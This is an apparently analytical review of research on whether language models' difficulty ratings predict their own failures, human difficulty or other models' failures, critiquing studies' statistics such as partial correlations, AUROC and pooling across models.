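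Noise in a control variable can create false evidence of self-reference. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. The correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, lowered it only to 0.33, but controlling for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02. Larger samples make the mistake more likely because the false link is more likely to be statistically significant.

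Unreliable human figures would affect the first worked example in the same way, even though its ratings are purely human-referenced. Suppose the human difficulty figures have a reliability of only 0.4, perhaps because just a few people attempted each task. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a version of the partial correlation formula that includes the control's reliability. With this formula, the partial correlation between the ratings and the model's own failures is 0.21 instead of 0.

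Keeping only the problems a model solved doesn't hold its failure rate constant either, because a model can solve a problem once and still fail it often. Bao and colleagues found that, among solved problems, models gave less stable answers across rewordings when more of the other models had failed (an average correlation of 0.49). But in their own example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem as first worded and then got only two of seven equivalent versions right.

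Randomness in single attempts also limits AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten runs and one that it solved in only one of ten. Scoring each task by its measured failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, the highest that any fixed rating for each task can reach, because every run of a task gets the same score, including the one run whose outcome differed from the other nine.

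When a model almost never fails, there are too few failures to test whether its ratings predict them. With two failures, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro had on the Korean exam, random ratings have an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. With 50 failures, the standard error would be about 0.04.

### Mistakes in the set-up

When the rating prompt includes the correct answer, a model's rating may not reflect that it would have answered the question wrong. Li and colleagues included the answer deliberately, to separate judging difficulty from solving. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* also gives models the questions "along with their respective answers", though for multiple-choice questions this may mean only the options. Ratings collected with the answer shown are poor evidence of whether a model can predict its own failures.

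If a model rates a task after attempting it, the rating can draw on the attempt, including the length of the solution. In Bao and colleagues' data, that length alone correlated 0.49 and 0.57 with the peer failure rate on the two sets of problems. Akimitsu avoids this by asking for ratings in a separate conversation and telling the model not to solve the task. A reasoning model may still work out an answer before giving its rating, so researchers should limit or inspect that reasoning where they can.

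Pooling data across models can create a link between ratings and failures that no single model shows. Suppose a strong model fails 10% of the tasks and rates every task 3, while a weak model fails 60% and rates every task 7. Within each model, the AUROC is 0.5. When pooled, the ratings have an AUROC of 0.77, because the higher ratings come from the model that fails more. If the weak model were overconfident and gave the lower ratings, pooling could instead hide a real link within each model. It is safer to compute the AUROC for each model separately and then average the results.

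### What each reading predicts

The table includes ratings that follow peer failures because these are easy to mistake for ratings that follow the model's own failures. It describes the case where measurements are reliable and nothing else influences the ratings. Real ratings may follow all three kinds of difficulty to some degree, which would produce results between those in the columns.

| Test | Self-referential | Following peers | Human-referenced |
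|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with own failures, after removing human and peer results | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Partial correlation with human difficulty, after removing own and peer results | About 0 | About 0 | Positive |
| AUROC for own failures where people and the model disagree | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 if peers share the model's failures | Below 0.5 |
| AUROC for own failures where the model and a peer disagree | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 or below | About 0.5 |
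| Fit to own failures and to a similar model's failures | Better for own | About equal | About equal |
| Ratings for "you" compared with ratings for other solvers | Order differs where the results differ | Same order as for models in general | Same order as for people |
| Training that changes the model's failure rates | Ratings change on the same tasks | Little change | Little change |

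## What do ratings follow when human results and model results are both known?

Li and colleagues collected difficulty ratings from 21 models on four exams, along with the models' own results and those of students. The models range from Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. The exams contain 667 medical licensing questions (USMLE), 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests, and 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Human difficulty is a continuous score for the USMLE and Cambridge questions and a label of easy, medium or hard for the SAT questions.

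Each model rated every question and, in a separate run, tried to answer it. Li and colleagues then compared the ratings with human difficulty, the models' results with human difficulty, and each model's ratings with its own errors. They didn't compute a partial correlation, so a link in one comparison may come entirely from a link in another.

### Ratings and human difficulty

Ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. The average was lowest on the medical questions (0.13) and highest on SAT mathematics (0.41). GPT-4.1's ratings had the highest correlation across the four exams, at 0.44. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.34, although it answered more questions correctly (95% against 91%). On SAT mathematics, the correlation was 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-32B, an older and weaker model.

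In all five cases where Li and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, the larger one matched people better on average: Llama 2 (0.04 and 0.10), Qwen2.5 (0.24 and 0.35), Qwen3 (0.26 and 0.31), GPT-4o (0.31 and 0.40) and GPT-4.1 (0.40 and 0.44). This suggests that making models larger does improve their ratings, although Li and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Their results do support the narrower claim that the reasoning models of 2025 had no advantage over GPT-4.1.

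GPT-5's low score probably has much to do with how it uses the labels. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models label 217 SAT-type reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard, with a prompt that didn't mention students. GPT-5 labelled none of them hard, and it labelled 57% of the hard questions easy. The published percentages imply that it labelled 36 questions medium, of which 28 were hard for students, 8 were medium and none were easy. GPT-5 could evidently identify many of the questions that students find hard, but its threshold for "medium" was about the same as the exam's threshold for "hard". It labelled the other 181 questions easy, so they are all tied in its ranking, which lowers the Spearman correlation (0.457).

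### Do the models' results match people's even less?

The second comparison uses the Rasch difficulty values that Li and colleagues fitted to the 21 models' answers. The table shows the correlation of these values with human difficulty next to the average correlation for ratings. The fourth column is a count from the figures Li and colleagues published.

| Exam | Ratings and human difficulty (average) | Model results and human difficulty | Models whose ratings fit people better than the model results do | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solve |
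|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.134 | 8 of 21 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge | 0.30 | 0.309 | 14 of 21 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.304 | 9 of 21 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.386 | 15 of 21 | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues say that models' own results match human results "even worse" than the models' difficulty ratings do. On average, though, the two match human results almost equally well. The ratings match better on all four exams for only six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning. GPT-5's ratings match better on three exams but worse on SAT mathematics. The claim therefore holds for the better raters but not for language models in general.

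The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The model results pool 21 models, which reduces noise, whereas each set of ratings comes from one model. But the model results rank questions only by how many of the 21 models got each one right, so the ranking has at most 22 steps. On the medical exam, 75.6% of the questions fall in the top three steps, meaning that at least 19 models solved each of them. This many ties limits how strongly the ranking can correlate with anything.

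The last column of the table gives the share of questions that over 90% of the models solved. In medicine, that share is 70.4% for the questions hardest for people and roughly 78% for the rest, so whether students struggle with a medical question is a poor predictor of whether these models will miss it. The gap is wider in SAT mathematics, where the shares are 32% and about 66%.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) allows a cleaner check because it compares ratings and answers from the same model. Six models rated and answered 466 USMLE questions and 370 from PANCE, the US certification exam for physician assistants. Xiong and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right and what probability the model gave to the correct option, which shows a near miss or a lucky guess.

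| Model | Exam | Ratings and human difficulty | Right or wrong answers and human difficulty | Probability of the correct option and human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | USMLE | 0.349 | 0.078 | 0.256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | PANCE | 0.411 | 0.152 | 0.307 |
| MedGemma 27B | USMLE | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.283 |
| MedGemma 27B | PANCE | 0.131 | 0.102 | 0.302 |
| Gemma 3 27B | USMLE | 0.077 | 0.201 | 0.272 |
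| Gemma 3 27B | PANCE | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.275 |

(The last two columns leave out the minus sign: models did worse on questions that people find hard.)

Gemma 4, the best rater of the six models, gives ratings that match human results better than its answers do. The same is true of MedGemma and Gemma 3 when their answers are scored as right or wrong, but when the probabilities are used instead, their answers match human results better than their ratings do. All three are Google models of similar size, so whether ratings or answers match better seems to depend on how good a rater the model is.

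The correlations in the table also depend heavily on how answers are scored. The most extreme example is Llama 3.1 70B, which Xiong and colleagues used only to answer questions. On PANCE, its right and wrong answers correlated 0.135 with human difficulty, while the probabilities it gave to the correct options correlated 0.386. The model usually solved the questions people find hard, but with less certainty. A study that counts only right and wrong answers will understate how far the same questions are hard for both people and models. Probabilities don't help with every model. GPT-OSS 120B reasoned before it answered, and the probability it gave to the correct option was nearly unrelated to human difficulty (0.021 and 0.061), probably because it had already settled on one option.

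### Why models agree with one another

On all four exams, the stronger models' ratings correlated more with each other than with difficulty for humans. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus" and take it as a sign that models share a non-human perception of difficulty.

The models do agree with each other, but this doesn't show that they share a private standard of difficulty. Two weather forecasters who work from the same maps and make the same, best possible forecast agree with each other perfectly and with the weather only some of the time, without sharing a private standard for what counts as rain. Language models likewise rate a question from the same text, and none of them has seen how the students did. Anything they all take from the text will make them agree, including the question's reputation among teachers and textbook writers, which is a human standard.

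If the consensus followed a machine standard, ratings should correlate with other models' failures even after controlling for human difficulty. Li and colleagues had the data to test this but don't report doing so.

Their results from averaging models suggest that the consensus is far from complete. They ranked the models by how well each matched people, then averaged the ratings of the best two, the best three and so on. On SAT mathematics, the correlation with human difficulty rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for the best 14, then fell as they added weaker ones. The 0.66 is somewhat inflated, because they picked the models using the same human data they then tested against. Averaging couldn't have improved on the best model if all the models had ranked the questions the same way, so much of the error in single ratings must have differed from model to model. On the medical questions,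 adding even a second model lowered the correlation.

### Role-playing a weak student

Li and colleagues also told the models to suppose that they were a weak, average or good student taking the exam. This typically changed their accuracy in answering questions by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing questions right without a role and 97.8% as a weak student.

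Asking the models to take on a student's role changed their ratings, but did not always bring them closer to human difficulty. On the same set of 1,338 questions, Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and human difficulty rose from 0.379 without a role to 0.496 as a weak student and 0.499 as an average one, but fell to 0.353 as a good student. DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.502 without a role to 0.448 as a weak student.

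The weak role made GPT-5's difficulty ratings fit student results better but barely changed the model's failures. Ratings that depended only on those failures wouldn't have improved this way. Part of the gain has a simpler explanation, which is that the weak role got GPT-5 to use the label "hard" at all.

Averaging a model's ratings across the roles worked more reliably than any single role. It raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise and don't claim that the models successfully imitated students. Their explanation seems right, especially for the SAT, where averaging several three-level labels gives a finer scale with fewer ties. The study lacks a control that averages the same number of ratings from the plain prompt.

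Weaker models may be better at simulating students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models role-play students answering questions and found that Gemma models, which are worse at mathematics, predicted real difficulty better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models. A model that solves nearly everything in every role makes too few errors to rank the questions by difficulty.

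### Ratings and the models' own errors

In the third comparison, the ratings predicted the models' own errors with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.67. Li and colleagues infer "a critical lack of introspection", but the inference is weak because they showed the models the correct answers and didn't ask about the models' own chances of success. The figures can still be informative if they are compared with the AUROC that a perfect rating of student difficulty would get.

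The medical results of Xiong and colleagues give a rough idea of that benchmark. If a model fails a share p of the questions, and its errors have a Spearman correlation ρ with human difficulty, then human difficulty predicts those errors with

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12p(1 − p))

For the six models on the USMLE questions, ρ ranges from 0.078 to 0.270. If each model missed a tenth of the questions, a model that rated difficulty for students perfectly would have an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.76, which would suggest only a modest ability to predict its own errors. Most of the models' actual ratings match student results only loosely, so their AUROCs should be close to 0.5, and they are.

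Strong models also made few errors, which makes their AUROCs less precise. Judging from its accuracy, GPT-5 missed about 36 medical questions, 33 Cambridge questions, 32 SAT reading and writing questions and 105 SAT mathematics questions. The standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05 with 30 errors and 0.03 with 105. GPT-5's four AUROCs (0.60, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.60) are all at least two standard errors above 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

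GPT-5's difficulty ratings were related to its own errors on SAT reading and writing, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that difficulty estimates are "effectively decoupled from the model's actual correctness". The AUROC was 0.72. Because GPT-5 used almost only two labels, this means that the higher label was about 44 percentage points more common among the questions it failed than among those it solved. This link isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the questions GPT-5 failed may also have been hard for students.

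GPT-5's ratings fit human results less well than GPT-4.1's do (0.34 against 0.44) and fit its own errors better (0.67 against 0.57). Two explanations are simpler than the idea that ratings become more self-referential in the stronger model. The few questions GPT-5 gets wrong are probably extremely hard, which makes them easier to spot. Some of the errors counted against other models may also have had nothing to do with difficulty. On the medical exam, GPT-4.1 scored 89.5% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 96.6%, while o4-mini scored 78%, below GPT-3.5 Turbo. These scores might be due to answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, and no difficulty rating could predict such errors.

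### Newer models on medical questions

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, from October 2026, repeats the first comparison with 12 models, most of them newer. It uses 201 questions from the same USMLE set and 158 from PANCE. Correlations with human difficulty ranged from 0.102 to 0.443 on USMLE and from 0.023 to 0.488 on PANCE. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest correlation on both, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.394 on USMLE and 0.421 on PANCE. On the full medical set, Li and colleagues' highest value was 0.36, for GPT-5, or 0.39 when they averaged its ratings across the roles.

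With about 200 questions, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way, so the order of the top few models is not reliable. But the commercial models as a group did clearly better than most of the open ones. Memorized data is unlikely to be the reason, because the best models did slightly better on the PANCE, whose difficulty figures were never public, than on the USMLE, whose figures have been public since 2024.

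The models that ranked the questions well often placed them poorly on the scale. The prompt defined difficulty as a percentile from 0 to 100, with questions spread evenly, so ratings should average about 50. On the USMLE questions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 25, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 and never rated a question above 68. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 and MedGemma averaged between 49 and 55, but their ratings had correlations of only 0.134, 0.160 and 0.102 with human difficulty.

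A strong model may rank questions by what it knows about students but set the overall level of its ratings by how easy it finds the questions itself. This would fit the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-5 correctly labelled some questions hard at its minimal reasoning setting but none at the medium setting, even though the questions were just as hard for students. But the medical ratings could also be low because the model gave the percentage of students who get each question wrong instead of a percentile. Most students get most exam questions right, so those percentages would average well below 50.

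The study also tested whether models rate difficulty better when given a description of what makes questions hard. Claude Opus 5 wrote a description of each difficulty level based on several hundred questions and their real difficulty, and the models then used these descriptions. Their ratings spread over more of the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly or clearly worse on both exams. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.443 to 0.436 on the USMLE questions. Either the strong models already used such principles or the descriptions left out something they had relied on.

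After seeing its own mistakes, Claude Opus 5 wrote separate guidance for comparing pairs of questions. One rule for PANCE is not to treat a question as easier because the fact it asks for seems elementary to a language model. This suggests that the model's own knowledge had influenced its judgements about students, although a model's explanation of its mistakes isn't strong evidence of their cause.

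### Human-referenced ratings that match people poorly

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 with human difficulty looks like a sign that ratings follow something else. It needn't be, for three reasons.

First, the text of a question may not reveal much about how students will do. According to Xiong and colleagues, the best entry in a 2024 contest to predict the difficulty of the same 201 USMLE questions reached a correlation of 0.25, even though contestants could train their systems on real student results. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.443 with no such training. Xiong and colleagues' own best system reached 0.447 by combining judgements and answers from open models with basic facts about each question and training on student results. The similar results from two such different methods are only a hint that there is little more information to find. On the SAT-type questions, Wang and colleagues trained a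 small language model, ConvBERT, on about 1,000 questions with known difficulty. It reached 0.632, barely more than the 0.600 GPT-4.1 reached without examples.

With 300 students per question, the standard error of a solve rate is under 3 percentage points, so noise in the human figures is not the explanation.

A second reason is that a single rating captures a model's judgement poorly. Xiong and colleagues also asked their six models which of two questions fewer examinees would answer correctly, and built a ranking from at least 40 such comparisons per question. Gemma 4's correlation with human difficulty on the USMLE questions rose from 0.349 with ratings to 0.424 with comparisons. Some of that gain comes from using many judgements instead of one, but the model and its knowledge of students were the same in both cases. Comparisons don't fix bad judgement, however, and Gemma 3's correlation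 on PANCE fell from 0.154 to 0.062.

Finally, the human standard that ratings follow may be a question's reputation for difficulty, which can be wrong. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The "Easy Trap"*, gave 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions to 770 second-year students at an Indonesian university, who worked without calculators. Four AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot) rated each question five times on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings correlated 0.52 to 0.70 with difficulty estimated by item response theory, and 0.60 to 0.78 with the share of students who failed each question. With only 32 questions, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 to 0.8, so these results don't show which system is best, or that models judge arithmetic better than medicine.

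The ratings were least accurate on fractions. The systems gave 100 ÷ ½ an average difficulty of 12 out of 100, but only 34% of the students got it right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many chose 50, as if dividing must make a number smaller. The systems gave a rating of 13 to a question that asked students to estimate 12/13 + 7/8, which is close to 2. Only 38% chose correctly, and common wrong answers were 19, the sum of the numerators, and 21, the sum of the denominators.

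La Hadi and colleagues argue that the systems rate "curricular difficulty", meaning how hard a question should be given when schools teach it. This fits the results better than the alternative explanation, that the systems rate these questions as easy for students because the systems themselves solve them easily. The alternative would apply equally to whole numbers and decimals, but outside fractions the ratings rose with student difficulty. The curriculum explanation isn't established, because the evidence comes from 11 fraction questions, and ratings based on the number of steps in a calculation would look much the same. Comparing the ratings with the school grade in which Indonesian students first meet each skill would help, though skills taught in later grades also tend to take more steps.

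The order of the ratings is harder to explain by the systems' own failures. Models of this strength almost certainly solve all 32 questions nearly every time, so their failure rates differ too little to rank the questions by. Yet their ranking partly matched the students' results. A rating of 12 for 100 ÷ ½ is badly wrong for these students, but it still more likely reflects what people teach and write about fractions than any record of the model's own mistakes.

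## How well do ratings predict the rater's own failures?

Li and colleagues asked about test takers, so their results don't show how well a model's ratings predict its own failures. Akimitsu's 60 economics problems allow a cleaner test because the 38 models rated them from 1 to 10 without solving them first. Each model also attempted each unaltered problem ten times.

The ratings correlated weakly with accuracy (−0.185). The correlation is negative, as expected, because a model should solve fewer of the problems it rates as hard. The table divides the 2,157 rated model-problem pairs into four groups by rating.

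| Group | Range of ratings | Accuracy | Accuracy with an irrelevant passage added | Pairs never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated easiest | 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| Second | 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| Third | 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| Rated hardest | 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

Models did much worse on the problems they rated hardest. Lower on the scale, the ratings predicted almost nothing about failure, and models were about as likely to correctly answer a problem they rated 6 as one they rated 2. The AUROC estimated from the four groups is roughly 0.60.

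Some problems were far harder than others for nearly every model. Average accuracy on the unaltered versions ranged from 98.7% on the easiest problem to 0.3% on the hardest, and differences between problems account for about 28% of the variance in the correctness of individual answers. Ratings that perfectly matched the average difficulty for all 38 models would therefore have had a correlation of about −0.53 with correctness. The actual ratings fall far short of that and miss most of what is hard for models in general. A model that can't rank problems by shared difficulty is unlikely to predict its own particular weaknesses.

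Pooling 38 models may also hide part of the link between each model's ratings and its own failures, and there are signs of this. The strongest model solved 83% of the unaltered problems and the weakest 27%, yet a model's average rating was almost unrelated to its accuracy (Spearman correlation −0.07). If all the models had rated difficulty by their own failures on a common scale, the weaker ones would have given higher ratings. With only 38 models, though, the correlation between average rating and accuracy is uncertain by about 0.3 either way.

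Without human solve rates for these problems, it is unclear whether the weak link between ratings and accuracy exists because models rate difficulty by their own failures. If students also fail the problems in the hardest-rated group most often, ratings based on human standards could have produced the same table. Because all 38 models attempted every problem, the data could be used to test whether a model's ratings predict its own failures better than those of other models.

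### When a change in wording causes more failures

The irrelevant passage provides a second test, because it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points without changing any problem's topic or method. Akimitsu also collected ratings for the altered versions, and the ratings fell by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale (p = 0.071). If anything, the models rated the altered problems as slightly easier.

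That fall could be chance, but the 95% interval, about −0.38 to +0.02, excludes any rise above about 0.02. Across problems, ratings are about 0.1 higher when accuracy is 12 points lower, so even ratings tied this loosely to failure should have risen by about 0.1.

Ratings that followed peer failures should have risen as well, since 37 of the 38 models did worse with the passage. Nobody measured how the passage affects students, but if it distracts them too, as seems likely, ratings that followed human solve rates should also have risen. Ratings based on a problem's reputation would have stayed about the same, because reputation depends mostly on topic and method. The result fits reputation-based ratings best, but the models may simply not have recognised the passage as misleading, in which case they would have left their ratings unchanged whichever standard they were applying.

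Adding the passage lowered accuracy most on problems that models had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest-rated group compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves. When Akimitsu left out the pairs that models solved less than half the time, the remaining trend was no longer statistically significant. Whatever the cause, ratings of the original problems predict failure with an AUROC of only about 0.55 once the passage is added.

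### Predictions about the model itself

Akimitsu describes a request to rate the task's difficulty without saying for whom. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* includes a sorting test that explicitly specifies difficulty for the model. Fifteen models each sorted 250 groups of four exam questions and were scored on the share of question pairs they put in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%, though part of this gap arose because small models lost points for returning rankings in the wrong format. GPT-4.1 reached 73%, ahead of the reasoning model o4-mini at 67%.

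These scores are weaker evidence that the models can predict their failures than they seem, because the true order also depends on answer length. It puts correctly answered questions ahead of the others, then orders the questions within each group by the length of the answer. The four reasoning models got 88.2% of the questions right, so if their errors were spread at random, only about 21% of pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In the other 79%, the order depended on length alone. A model that guessed at random which questions it would fail, but correctly predicted which answer would be longer 73% of the time, would score 68%, almost exactly what these models scored. Predicting length takes little self-knowledge, since a question that calls for a calculation will usually need a longer answer than one that calls for a fact.

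In another experiment, each model was asked to write a multiple-choice question that it expected to get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which "berry" isn't botanically a berry. It predicted it would get this wrong because everyday usage dominates its training data, but it answered correctly.

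The berry question is a well-known trap for people, so it seems to reflect what people find hard rather than what the model does. However, the evidence is anecdotal, and the task is awkward because a model that can supply the correct answer while writing a question can usually supply it again.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks attempting them. Removing conjectures that were already settled or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled 9 of the 87, or 10.3%.

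The forecasts were far too high but still helped to rank the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, and even this understates the uncertainty because the successes weren't independent. One argument settled two linked conjectures, and another settled three.

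Human solve rates can't explain this ranking, because they were zero for every conjecture on the list. Reputation could explain part of it, since mathematicians write about which open problems look within reach and which need new ideas. The forecasts may also reflect work the model had already begun, since it solved two other conjectures while compiling the list. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether it picked out conjectures that suited it or ones any strong model would have settled.

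Forecasts made before an agent sees any results from its work on a task can be almost useless for predicting failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent with no training in judging its chances stated its confidence after choosing its first action but before seeing the result. The AUROC was 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. The stated confidence was mostly noise around a constant, because the agent stated exactly 0.50 for each of 64 tasks when it gave its single most likely output. After it saw the result of its first action, the AUROC rose to 0.825.

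### Effort ratings after answering

Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected most of their ratings after the model had answered. Twelve models did 38 tasks, from unscrambling words to competitive programming, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for effort, ability, confidence and four other qualities. The prompt did not define these terms. The effort rating usually predicted failure best. On tasks with one correct answer, its AUROC averaged 0.747 across the models.

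Much of that comes from distinguishing between kinds of task. The AUROC for effort drops to 0.633 when the comparison includes only mathematical and programming tasks, and to 0.640 when it includes only common-sense tasks. The ratings also predicted failure better in subject areas where accuracy varied more from task to task. A model could do fairly well by rating every chess problem as high effort and every reading question as low effort, even though those ratings would not show which chess problems it got wrong.

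To find out what else might explain the link, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used logistic regression to predict each model's odds of a correct answer. They included the effort rating and either the length of the text or Claude Opus 4.7's difficulty ratings for language models and for college graduates. The table gives the average coefficient for effort.

| What the regression holds constant | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
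|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt and answer | −0.739 | −0.784 |
| Rated difficulty for people | −0.406 | −0.150 |
| Rated difficulty for language models | −0.272 | −0.250 |
| Both difficulty ratings | −0.267 | −0.141 |

A coefficient of −0.739 means that when an effort rating is one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer are 0.48 times as high (e^−0.739), where a factor of 1 would mean no link. With both difficulty ratings held constant, the factor is 0.77 on the standard tasks and 0.87 on the hard ones.

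Difficulty that an outside model can detect therefore explains most of why effort ratings are useful, and length explains little. The improvement in fit from adding effort shrinks even more than the coefficient. On the standard tasks it falls from 0.088 to 0.0075, on a scale where 0.2 counts as excellent.

On the standard tasks, controlling for rated difficulty for language models weakens the link between effort ratings and failure more than controlling for rated difficulty for people does, and adding the rating for people afterwards barely changes the link (−0.272 to −0.267). This suggests that on these tasks, effort ratings predict failure mainly because they follow what is hard for models in general. On the hard tasks, controlling for rated difficulty for people weakens the link more, so no single standard fits both sets. Effort remains a statistically significant predictor on the hard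 tasks in only 6 of the 12 models.

The coefficients that remain after both controls could reflect some self-reference, but the controls are too crude to establish it. Each control is a whole-number rating from one run of one model, and controlling for a noisy measure of difficulty does not fully remove the effect of real difficulty. Claude's two ratings also come from the same source and may differ less than actual human and model results do. The measured failure rate of the other 11 models would be a much stronger control, and the study already contains the answers needed to compute it.

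The models also gave their effort ratings after answering. Even if those ratings reflected the models' own difficulty, they would show only that a model can judge a finished attempt, which is easier than predicting a failure in advance.

### Larger models report less effort

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which wouldn't happen if the ratings reflected only a fixed idea of each task's difficulty. The correlation between model size and reported effort was −0.45 on the standard tasks and −0.25 on the hard ones. Between size and confidence, it was 0.25 on the standard tasks and −0.08 on the hard ones.

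But the models also ranked the tasks by effort in nearly the same order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.83 for average effort ratings on the standard tasks and 0.81 on the hard ones. These values correspond to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 across pairs of models. Agreement on confidence was lower, with a W of 0.57 on the standard tasks and 0.58 on the hard ones.

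These two findings are compatible. The order of the ratings could come from a shared idea of which tasks are demanding, while how high or low they are overall depends on the model. A strong model would then rate every task as less effort than a weak one does, but its ratings still wouldn't identify the tasks that it in particular is bad at.

The size effect is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Larger models gave lower ratings for self-esteem as well, with an even stronger correlation (−0.54 and −0.47), which greater capability doesn't obviously explain. Larger models may have been trained differently, in ways that shift how they use such scales. The significance tests add little support, because even the correlation of −0.08 is marked as significant at p < 0.001. That would require well over a thousand independent observations, and there were only 12 models.

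High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are generic, however. If the models fail on the same tasks, accurate ratings of their own failures would agree just as closely. Checking this would require Kendall's W for the models' actual accuracies, which is missing. If it were also about 0.8, the agreement in effort ratings would be no evidence against self-reference. If it were 0.5, the ratings would agree much more closely than accurate ratings of the models' own failures would.

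The wording of the question may explain the contrast with Akimitsu's models, whose average difficulty ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy. They were asked about "difficulty", which sounds like a property of the problem, rather than "effort", which has to be someone's. They also rated the problems before attempting them, which could explain the contrast too.

### Declining to answer

A model's choices can be better evidence than its ratings, because they show whether it uses the information it has about itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline questions from the hard tasks. In some conditions, the models first considered how confident they were or how much effort a question would take. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

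| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 |

A model that declined questions at random would stay at the figure in the first column. The top three models clearly did better than that, and considering effort helped Claude in particular. The others gained little. The ratings Gemini gave before answering became more informative when it considered effort or ability, but it still hardly ever declined.

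The study's other measure, F1, combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong and the share of its failures that it avoided by declining. F1 is a poor guide here because the models fail so often. Claude's best F1 was 0.594, but it would have scored 0.84 by declining every question.

Considering confidence, effort and ability together produced the largest gains, including a rise to 53.4% for DeepSeek. Declining questions can't explain all of DeepSeek's gain. Even if it would have failed every question it declined, its F1 of 0.479 implies accuracy of only about 47% on the rest. Thinking about the question first probably also improved some of its answers.

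If a model declines the questions that look hard for anyone, its accuracy on the rest will usually rise, so this evidence doesn't show whether the models judged difficulty by their own failures or by human standards.

### A game that controls for guesses about people

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to separate these possibilities. A model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. To play well, the model should keep the questions it can answer and delegate those it can't, but it never has to state its confidence.

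Each model had first taken the questions as an ordinary test. Ackerman then correlated its results on that test with its choices in the game, controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and, on the science questions, for people's difficulty ratings. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly. The model chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to over 80%, and its estimate was the average of these ranges, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

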